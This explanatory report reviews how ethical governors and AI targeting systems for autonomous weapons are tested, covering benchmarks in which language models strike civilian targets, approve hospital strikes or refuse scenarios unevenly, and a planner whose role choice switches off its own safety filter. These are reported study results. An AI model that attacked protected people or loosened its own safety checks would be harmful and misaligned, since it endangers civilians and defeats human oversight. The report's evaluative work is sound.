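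Poor recognition probably does not explain the failure, since the drone could classify bystanders. The researchers' listed conditions for marking a target concern only whether the identification is reliable, not who is near the target. Nothing in those conditions would stop a drone from marking a target near a crowd. The same fault may partly explain the drone's success at completing missions, because a drone that marks every target it finds will complete more missions than one that leaves some unmarked.

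A governor could supply the missing check. Testers could run the same configurations with and without one, then count how many marks near bystanders it prevented and how many missions failed because of it. They would need both numbers, because a governor that blocked every mark would prevent all marks near bystanders but make the drone useless. Diller and colleagues tested the drone only without a governor, and they plan to try other agents and scenarios.

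The paper also describes limits of the method. People who know both robotics and the mission must do a lot of work to break down the principles and write software that reads the simulator's logs. A simulation cannot measure whether a physical kill switch works or whether the drone would survive enemy tampering.

### A scenario without civilians

Akay and colleagues tested their weighting formulas on a scenario that leaves out the hardest parts of a mixed scene. A light enemy armoured formation slowly approaches a friendly patrol equipped with an autonomous weapon. Neither the weapon's sensors nor outside intelligence has detected any civilians, and the weapon's "trusted" recognition system provides reliable scores for force protection and proportionality.

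The accuracy of the weapon's classifier is also an assumption. Of the objects it labels as targets, 85 percent are targets, and it finds 75 percent of all targets present. For non-targets, the figures are 95 and 92 percent. So 15 of every 100 objects labeled as targets would be something else, which is hard to reconcile with trusted recognition.

The four figures are also inconsistent with each other, at least if the classifier simply sorts objects into targets and non-targets. A classifier that correctly identifies 75 percent of targets and 92 percent of non-targets would be right in 85 percent of its target labels only if about 38 percent of the objects were targets. For 95 percent of its non-target labels to be right, about 16 percent of the objects would have to be targets.

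Akay and colleagues tested the formulas on 1,200 numbers drawn from a probability distribution, rather than in a simulated battle. The numbers represented scores for force protection and proportionality in two kinds of situation, with 300 numbers for each score in each kind. The order in which the formulas ranked the two situations depended on the weighting method. With equal weights, the two situations scored close together, at 9.5 and 9.0.

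The test therefore measures how the formulas respond to different numbers. It does not count strikes or civilian deaths, and nobody could use it to estimate how often the weapon would attack unlawfully. Akay and colleagues assume that acceptable ways to measure ethical qualities already exist, and leave indicators for proportionality to future work.

### Language models that choose targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, the October 2025 benchmark of military decisions, tested three language models: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional states in an air war. Each state could take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, from a list of 30 that included sending messages, cyber operations and strikes. After every turn, a language model summarised what had happened. The benchmark ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in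 the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

The list contained 15 kinds of strike. Five were on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a railway station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital. Every civilian or dual-use target had a fixed casualty value based on past events, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The benchmark counts only the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. It also calculates their average casualty value and the highest value in each simulation.

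| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | Two thirds | One third | One sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets, but these strikes were a small share of their actions. With six states taking up to three actions each per turn, a 14-turn simulation allows up to 252 actions, and even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes made up less than 2 percent of that maximum. The strikes were concentrated in some of the simulations, and in those with at least one, each model made about five on average. The models therefore differed much more in how often they began attacking civilian targets than in how many they attacked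 once they had begun.

With 30 simulations per model, some of the differences could be due to chance. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 had a statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes. LLaMA-3.1 was reliably more likely than either of the other models to attack at least one civilian target. The region made little difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini-2.5 attacked dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

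Across all three models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after the first turn, as a single-decision test does, would have missed this increase. But the average is a limited measure because it doesn't account for the number of strikes. One attack on a hospital has an average value of 210, while a hundred attacks on bridges have an average of 5, even though the bridge attacks would kill 500 people by the benchmark's figures.

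The list of actions named each target, such as "civilian hospital", so the models did not have to identify targets themselves. Military targets had no casualty value, so a strike on an airbase surrounded by houses counted as causing no casualties. The benchmark tests whether a model will choose a target labelled as civilian, but not how it handles the convoy problem, where the target is military and civilians are next to it.

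One stated limit of the benchmark is that half of the listed options were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The simulations also left out random events and uncertain information, and the casualty values did not account for the time of day, population density or warnings. There was no standard for acceptable behaviour and no comparison with human players, so the results do not show whether officers would have done better. The models were public versions, and a military version might behave differently.

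### Tests of newer models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, by having them read written scenarios and recommend a course of action. The 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. About three quarters come from civil wars and insurgencies, and 28 take place in cities. The legal problems include human shields, heritage sites and military targets beside protected buildings, so many scenarios mix military targets with protected people or sites.

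The main legal measure is the compliance score, which is the number of lawful recommendations divided by the number of times a legal constraint applied. A second measure is how often the relevant constraint appeared in the model's output.

| Model | Constraints mentioned | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
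| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model broke a legal constraint about once in 12 or 13 occasions. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of all violations, attacks on protected sites for 27 percent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 percent. The large commercial models mostly made mistakes in difficult cases, such as judging proportionality when an attack had several aims. The three small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

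Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mainly because they fail to notice that a constraint applies. Across the nine models, those that noticed constraints more often also obeyed them more often. But larger models may be better at both, so the pattern does not prove that one causes the other. Asking models to reason step by step before they answer gives better evidence. Five of the models could do this, and their compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 94.5 percent.

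Refusals were a poor indicator of legal caution. All three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union that involved similar violence. When an adviser refuses, the commander gets no help. A governor's refusal would have to count as a decision not to fire, and that decision would depend on where the war was being fought.

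The small models matter for autonomous weapons because a drone that loses its radio link can use only the computer it carries. Li and colleagues ran these models on a gaming laptop and compressed them by storing each number in the model with fewer bits. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits to 4 cut its compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. The compressed models were faster but still took 17 to 20 seconds on average for each decision, and they met the researchers' five-second limit in fewer than 15 percent of scenarios.

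In another test, the researchers deleted sentences from the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 percent of the sentences were missing, and to 0.52 when 60 percent were. False reports lowered the score more than deletions did. It fell to 0.48 when the researchers replaced 40 percent of the information. Models that lacked information about terrain and civilians often just compared troop numbers, and did not become more cautious or ask for clarification. The score covers the choice of targets, the use of forces, timing and the protection of the model's own side, but not legal compliance, so the test cannot show how many more unlawful attacks the models would have recommended.

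Three military lawyers turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, used them to mark the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the models tested. Human experts marked the answers to 27 of the scenarios as well, and the three models agreed with them in 85 to 93 percent of cases. The top two models are 3.5 points apart, which is within this margin of error, so their order is uncertain, but the gap between large and small models is far too big for marking errors to explain. For proportionality, compliance means agreement with the lawyers' checklist, and other experts might have written a stricter or looser one.

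Li and colleagues report testing every model in January and February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 only in March, so unless they had early access, either the dates or the model name is wrong. They acknowledge that the scenarios simplify real combat, that some categories contain few cases and that a laptop differs from classified military hardware. They conclude that current models are not ready to make tactical decisions without supervision.

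### Knowing the rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on their knowledge of US military rules, though a model can know a rule and still break it. The 519 multiple-choice questions come from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps course on rules of engagement, and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4 percent correct, and Mistral 7B did worst, with 81.1 percent. Guessing would give about 33 percent, since each question has three options.

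GPT-4o also attacked civilian targets in about a third of its simulated air wars. The two tests used different tasks and possibly different versions of the model, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a high score on legal questions is weak evidence of how a model will choose targets.

In one sample question, a unit finds a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can get this right by matching the wording of the rule, without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Some questions don't involve targets, such as a sample about how an ethics official should answer a request about a senior officer's financial disclosure.

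Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families drafted the questions, and people checked them against the original texts. Models from the same families also took the test, and the questions GPT wrote were the hardest. Johns and colleagues found that models were better at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values. They warn that the test leaves out unreliable sensors, enemy deception and multi-step plans, and that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

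### A planner that can relax its own constraints

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a counter-drone simulation in which a language model controlled which safety constraints applied. One team of robots defends an area while another tries to enter it, and a separate language model directs each team. The defending team's model has full information about its own robots but receives information about opponents only when they are in view. It gives each defender one of four roles: guard the edge, scout, capture an intruder or neutralise one.

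A safety filter then checks each robot's movements before the robot carries them out. When a robot is trying to capture an intruder, the filter enforces a minimum distance between them, and at least two robots must surround the intruder. When a robot is meant to neutralise an intruder, the filter drops the minimum distance so that the robot can ram the intruder, which puts both out of action.

The filter resembles an ethical governor because it sits between a decision and the machine that carries it out. But the planner's choice of role also determines which constraints the filter applies. In one test, the system has to classify contacts from images and can get them wrong. If the planner misclassified a civilian drone as an attacker and ordered a robot to neutralise it, the filter would no longer keep the robot at a distance from it. In Arkin's design, the software that proposes an attack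 cannot switch off the rules in this way.

Acharya and colleagues report that they could change the team's behavior by changing the roles, without redesigning the robots' controllers. They wanted to know whether an untrained language model could plan for a team, and they do not claim that the simulation resembles real operations. The simulated robots move on a flat surface, their sensors detect everything in view without noise, and messages arrive without delay.

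### The tests compared

The table sets out what each test used and measured.

| Test | System | Scenes | Source of perception | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin and colleagues | Ethical governor on a simulated aircraft | Two described | Facts supplied by the scenario | Whether the governor blocks or changes an attack | Blocked one attack and changed the other; no error rate |
| Diller and colleagues | Drone that finds and marks targets, without a governor | 215 configurations | Rendered images | Difficulty of the tasks passed, and share passed | Good recognition; low confidence in withholding marks near bystanders |
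| Akay and colleagues | Formulas for weighting ethical scores | Two kinds of situation, 1,200 sampled numbers | Assumed to be reliable | Ranking of the situations | Ranking depends on the weighting method |
| *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* | Three language models | 90 simulated air wars | Named targets | Civilian and dual-use strikes, casualty values | Civilian strikes in one sixth to two thirds of simulations |
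| Li and colleagues | Nine language models | 136 written scenarios | Written descriptions | Share of legal constraints obeyed | 31% to 92% |
| Johns and colleagues | 21 language models | 519 multiple-choice questions | Written questions | Correct answers | 81.1% to 95.4% |
| Acharya and colleagues | Language models directing teams of robots | Teams of varying size | Simulator data, and images in one test | Team behaviour under different roles | Roles changed behaviour without new controllers |

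## What simulated tests show about real engagements

A good result in simulation could support four claims about a governor: that its code follows its rules, that the rules match the law, that the weapon perceives the scene correctly, and that civilians suffer less harm than they would if people made the decisions. A test that supports one claim may provide no evidence for the others.

### Four claims and their evidence

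| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The code follows its rules | A formal proof, or runs with perfect labels and known correct outputs | The governor permits an attack while a prohibition is true |
| The rules express the law | Verdicts from independent lawyers on the same scenes | A proximity rule blocks a lawful attack beside a cemetery |
| The weapon perceives correctly | Real sensor data from places like the mission area, with verified labels | A civilian bus gets the label "military truck" |
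| Civilians suffer less harm than under human decision | Human and machine decisions on the same cases, with verified outcomes | The weapon kills fewer civilians per strike, but commanders order many more strikes |

Simulation works best for the claim about the code, because testers who supply perfect labels know what the governor should do in every scene.

To compare the governor's rules with the law, testers would need lawyers to write down a verdict for each simulated scene before running the governor. The lawyers would probably agree on most questions of distinction but much less on proportionality. Where they disagreed, testers could report only how often the governor's output fell within the range of their answers.

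The claim about civilian harm also depends on how often commanders use the weapon. Suppose they order 100 strikes with ordinary weapons, and each strike kills an average of 0.2 civilians, or 20 in total. An autonomous weapon that killed an average of 0.1 would halve the deaths per strike. But if it were cheap and quick enough that commanders ordered 300 strikes, it would kill 30 civilians in total.

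### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a governor fails in a share p of all scenes, and testers run it on n scenes that they choose independently. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is close enough once n is above about 30.

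| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 215 | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Arkin and colleagues described two scenes, so a governor could handle both correctly and still fail most of the time. Diller and colleagues tested a drone in 215 configurations, and it often marked targets near bystanders. If a drone had never done so in 215 independent runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 1.4 percent, or one failure in 70 runs. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so testers would then need about 4,700 runs to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000.

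Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 may be too high, because a fleet that assessed 10,000 possible targets a month would make about ten wrong decisions each month.

Large numbers of runs also take time. On one simulator, 3,000 runs of a 30-minute mission would take 1,500 hours, or about two months. Testers can use many computers at once or speed up the simulation, but decision software built to run in real time may behave unrealistically when sped up. Diller and colleagues' system also offers a simple overhead simulation in which a stand-in model replaces the drone's own software. This is faster, but testers would have to show that the stand-in makes the same mistakes as the original.

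### Why variants of one scene are weaker evidence

The bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of scenes that the testers sampled. Suppose a governor never fails when its map is current but fails in 10 percent of scenes where the map is out of date. If one test scene in 1,000 has an out-of-date map, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000, and there is a 74 percent chance that 3,000 runs will show no failures. In a city where 20 percent of scenes have out-of-date maps, the same governor would fail in 2 percent of scenes, which is 20 times the bound of 0.1 percent.

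No test can cover every combination of conditions. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. The department advises testers to spread test runs across the conditions a system may meet, because repeating a test under identical conditions shows only how much the system's behaviour varies in those conditions.

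The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenes with 100 small variations of each. If a governor mishandles a scene because it has no rule for ambulances, it will probably fail in nearly all the variations of that scene. Statisticians use a correction for clustered data like this:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of variations per scene, and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same).

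| r | Effective number of runs | Approximate upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Testers cannot estimate r from a test with no failures, because they need some failures to see whether failures cluster. Diller and colleagues' 215 configurations were all variations of one search scene, so a result with no failures would have been weak evidence about a different kind of town. Testers would usually learn more from 30 new scenes than from 3,000 new variations of an old one.

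### Which errors a governor could stop

The errors behind real civilian deaths correspond to different parts of Arkin's governor, and some correspond to none.

| Error in real strikes | Part that might stop it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | Certainty threshold | The software may be confident and wrong |
| Protected site recorded as military | Prohibitions | They rely on the same record |
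| Undetected civilians | Collateral damage estimator | It counts only people whom sensors or records report |
| Secondary explosions | None | The estimator uses only the weapon's own damage radii |
| Civilians who arrive after release | None | The governor cannot recall a bomb |
| Excessive harm that a commander accepts | Estimator and necessity table | People assign the necessity score and can raise it |
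| Weapon malfunction | None before the strike | The ethical adaptor responds only after the harm |

A governor could help most when people discount relevant information that the system already has. When planners in Mosul decided that children near a target were only passing through, a governor could have kept the children in the casualty count. It would not have protected the school in Minab if its database still showed the building as part of the naval base.

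McNeal's figures put a rough upper limit on the benefit. Only 8 of every 100 recorded cases came from a deliberate proportionality decision, so a governor that prevented only bad decisions of this kind would address at most those 8. It would probably address fewer, because some of those decisions may have been lawful, and a governor that applied the law correctly would have permitted them.

These are shares of cases, not deaths. In Hathaway and Khan's records from Iraq and Syria, cases with questionable proportionality judgments accounted for at least a quarter of casualties, so better judgments might save more lives than the 8 percent suggests.

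### The cost of a stricter identification threshold

Because misidentification caused 70 of every 100 cases in McNeal's figures, a higher threshold for identifying targets could have a larger effect, but the weapon would also fail to identify more real targets. The earlier hypothetical town square, with 5 fighters and 195 civilians, shows the trade-off. Suppose the classifier's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that it correctly classifies 95 percent of each group at the original threshold.

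| Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters correctly flagged | Average number of civilians flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 9.8 | 33% |
| 2.5% | 91% | 4.9 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 76% | 1.0 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 0.2 | 94% |

Moving from the first row to the third cuts false flags by 90 percent. If misidentified strikes fell by the same proportion, the stricter threshold would prevent 63 of McNeal's 70 cases. If the governor also made perfect proportionality decisions, it would address up to 71 of the 100 cases. However, the weapon would miss 24 percent of fighters instead of 5 percent.

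The estimate of 63 is optimistic because a threshold stops only mistakes made with low certainty. If half of the 70 cases came from confident errors, such as a wrong record or a false story that everyone believed, the threshold would prevent about 32. McNeal's figures do not separate confident errors from uncertain ones.

Missed targets can also lead to deaths. A fighter the weapon does not fire on may attack a patrol or village the next day. A commander who thinks the weapon holds fire too often may lower its threshold for firing or send an aircraft that has no governor.

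### What simulations tend to leave out

The statistics above assume that scenes arrive at random, but an enemy can choose them. Suppose a classifier mistakes any truck with a certain roof pattern for a rocket launcher, and one civilian truck in 10,000 has that pattern by chance. Random testing would probably miss the fault. An enemy who found it could paint the pattern on 20 buses to provoke an attack on civilians. Testers therefore also need people who deliberately search for such weaknesses, and these people may find some no matter how many random runs were clean.

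Simulators usually give the weapon a correct map. Testers could supply an older one instead, but they would need to know how often real records are wrong. Investigators could estimate this by auditing a random sample. If they checked 500 records and found errors in 25, testers could put errors into 5 percent of the simulated records. Testers would also have to copy the pattern of errors, since a whole district's records may go out of date at once after a battle.

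A test that scores the governor when it permits or blocks a strike will miss civilians who arrive after the weapon is released. The simulation has to continue until impact, with traffic and pedestrians moving realistically. Even then, failing to account for an unpredictable arrival may not be a fault in the governor, so testers should record both the harm and whether the weapon could have predicted it.

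Sensor faults are easier to add, since testers can freeze a camera image, shift a position reading or delay a message. The Department of Defense recommends test interfaces that can alter sensor readings and inject software faults, but warns that such inputs may not capture the complexity of real environments. Real faults can also occur together, as when smoke hides the street while jamming cuts the link to a second drone.

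Pressure on operators is perhaps the hardest part of a real engagement to simulate. A volunteer in a simulator knows that nobody will die and that no general is waiting for the target to be destroyed. Tests without operators cannot show whether operators would raise a target's necessity score or get used to dismissing warnings.

Armed forces also change how they use weapons. The US military built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit stationary targets such as buildings, and crews later found ways to use it against moving vehicles. A weapon whose governor passed its tests on convoys in open country could a year later be patrolling a city, where those test results would no longer apply.

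### The gap between simulation and the field

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real performance the "reality gap". It appears when a simulation leaves out uncertainties or interactions that affect the real machine. The Department of Defense guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement, and warns that relying too heavily on simulated results can lead to unexpected problems in the field. It sets out ways to check for a gap but does not quantify it. Arkin and colleagues' governor and Diller and colleagues' drone were both tested in simulation, so neither test measured the gap.

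Testers can check a simulator's predictions by running the same scenes in the simulator and in live flights, with unarmed aircraft and actors or dummies on the ground. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will mark a civilian as a target in 2 percent of flights, and the drone does so in 6 of 100 live flights. If the true rate were 2 percent, the chance of 6 or more such flights would be only about 1.5 percent, so the testers should suspect that the simulator underestimates the risk. The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of results as well as the average, because a simulator could predict the average miss distance correctly but fail to predict occasional very large misses.

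Live tests are too expensive to replace simulation. Even after 100 live flights without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent. Testers can run thousands of simulated scenes to find the conditions where the system performs worst, then use live flights to check the simulator in those conditions. If the simulated and live results differ, testers should correct the simulator before relying on further simulated runs.

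### Current guidance on testing

Much of the current US guidance is meant to keep developers from building a system to pass a known test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The set must resemble real operations, include unfamiliar examples, and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also evaluate the AI as part of the complete system, including any performance lost when engineers compress it for a smaller computer.

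The manual's procedures do not cover generative AI, such as language models, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense planned to add both once test methods had matured. The 2024 procedures would cover an ethical governor with written rules and a conventional image classifier, but not a language model that chose targets.

The 2025 guidebook also describes task-based certification, in which a system earns approval for particular tasks, as a human trainee does. Testers might approve a weapon for attacking radars in an uninhabited area but not for attacking convoys in a town. A narrower task is easier to test statistically because it has fewer kinds of scene to sample.

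*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observes that formal verification is difficult to apply to machine learning. Armed forces therefore depend mainly on simulations and operational tests, which show only part of how a system performs and fails. Goussac and Boulanin argue that armed forces need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. They also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols.

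Demands for speed leave less time for such testing. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, which began in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Ukrainian units can buy drones and other AI systems from an online government marketplace. Suppliers reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. Frequent software updates add to the testing burden because a passing result applies only to the version tested. If an update could affect any of the governor's decisions, testers would have to repeat the runs or show why the earlier results still apply.

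International guidance is less developed. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes a dialogue on whether experts from the United States, China and other countries could agree on principles for testing weapons with significant AI components. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, includes data and assurance among the areas of shared understanding at its March 2025 conference. These areas could serve as a baseline for later talks.

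### Would machines do better than soldiers?

Arkin claims that autonomous weapons could behave better than soldiers in comparable circumstances, partly because they do not need to protect themselves and do not act out of fear or anger. He does not expect them to behave perfectly.

In the US Army Surgeon General's survey of troops in Iraq, those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Although the troops had received ethical training, 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Fifty-five percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

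A checkpoint illustrates Arkin's argument well. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers the last 100 metres in about seven and a half seconds. A soldier who suspects a bomb has to decide within that time whether to shoot, and may kill a family whose driver did not see the signal to stop. A robot could let the car reach it, and if the car did contain a bomb, the army would lose a machine. This advantage shrinks if soldiers or a crowd are behind the robot, because waiting would then put them in danger.

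The recorded airstrikes offer less support for the argument that machines would make better decisions because they don't fear for their lives. Most of the planners were far from the target and in no immediate danger, so removing that fear would have changed little. They misread ordinary behaviour, relied on old records and failed to detect families indoors. A machine with the same information could make the same mistakes.

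Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, profit and a desire for power, and says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But his list also includes deaths from error, accident and collateral damage, which software can cause too. In McNeal's figures, identification failures and malfunctions account for 92 percent of cases. These figures suggest that Arkin's argument applies much better to some kinds of killing than to others, but they do not refute it, because they cover planned US operations and leave out atrocities by troops on the ground.

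Supporters can still point to human weaknesses in the airstrike records, where staff reworked estimates under pressure and interpreted new evidence to fit what they already believed. Well-designed software would not be affected by fatigue or pressure, and could block a strike based on a single six-month-old report. Supporters can add that the software only has to improve on this record.

Opponents can reply that a person sometimes notices a problem that nobody thought to encode, as when someone involved in the west Mosul strike objected that the children probably lived nearby. A machine without knowledge of local customs would have had no basis for flagging this. Supporters can answer that the objection did not stop the strike.

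Some of the benefits do not require an autonomous weapon. Arkin suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could watch for unethical conduct and report it, and an unarmed robot could do this. A governor could also check strikes that human planners propose. According to *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), AI tools could help planners understand where civilians are and reduce incidental harm. But such benefits are "not automatic" and depend on good data, robust systems and controls that leave legal and ethical judgments to people.

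### A trial without weapons

Armed forces could test Arkin's claim by running an unarmed autonomous system alongside a human team. For each possible target, the system would receive the same information as the team and record whether it would attack, with what weapon, and how much harm it predicted. The team would make the real decision without seeing the system's answer. In staged exercises, a second team could use the governor as an adviser, to test whether people and software together do better than either alone.

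Independent investigators would then establish who was at each site and what happened to them. They should not know which decision-maker approved each attack. They would need site visits, witnesses and local records as well as video.

The comparison is harder when the human team and the machine disagree. If the team attacked and the machine would have held back, investigators can examine the harm the machine would have prevented. If the machine would have attacked and the team did not, there is no strike to investigate, so investigators would have to establish whether the target was genuine and estimate how many civilians an attack would have hit.

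The human team's choices also affect what the machine sees. If an analyst moves a drone to look behind a house, the machine benefits from that decision. Staged exercises with actors and dummy weapons would let the team and the machine each direct their own sensors, and the organisers would know every person's identity in advance. Exercises would be less realistic than real missions, so the trial would need both.

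Before starting, the organisers would have to fix the software version, the certainty thresholds and the definition of an error. They would count wrongful approvals and missed lawful targets separately. They would also need a fair standard of human performance for comparison. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests using human performance as a baseline for autonomous systems, but warns that suitable standards may not exist and that some depend on expert interpretation.

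Suppose the human team and the machine judge the same 1,000 cases. The humans wrongly approve 20 attacks and the machine wrongly approves 10, including 5 that the humans also approved. That leaves 15 errors that only the humans made and 5 that only the machine made. If both were equally prone to error, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. This would be fair evidence that the machine made fewer wrongful approvals, but it would support Arkin's claim only if the machine's errors were not much deadlier.

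If actual civilian harm is rare, the trial would have to be much larger. Suppose 1 percent of human-approved strikes harm civilians, and a machine would halve that rate. If humans and the machine judged separate sets of strikes, researchers would need about 4,700 strikes in each set for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Having both judge the same cases could reduce this number if they tended to make the same mistakes.

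The trial would also miss some effects of arming the system. An enemy has little reason to deceive a system that cannot fire, and commanders cannot use it to order more strikes. If the unarmed system did well, a cautious next step would be to approve it for one narrow task, investigate every strike, and compare the harm with the trial's predictions.
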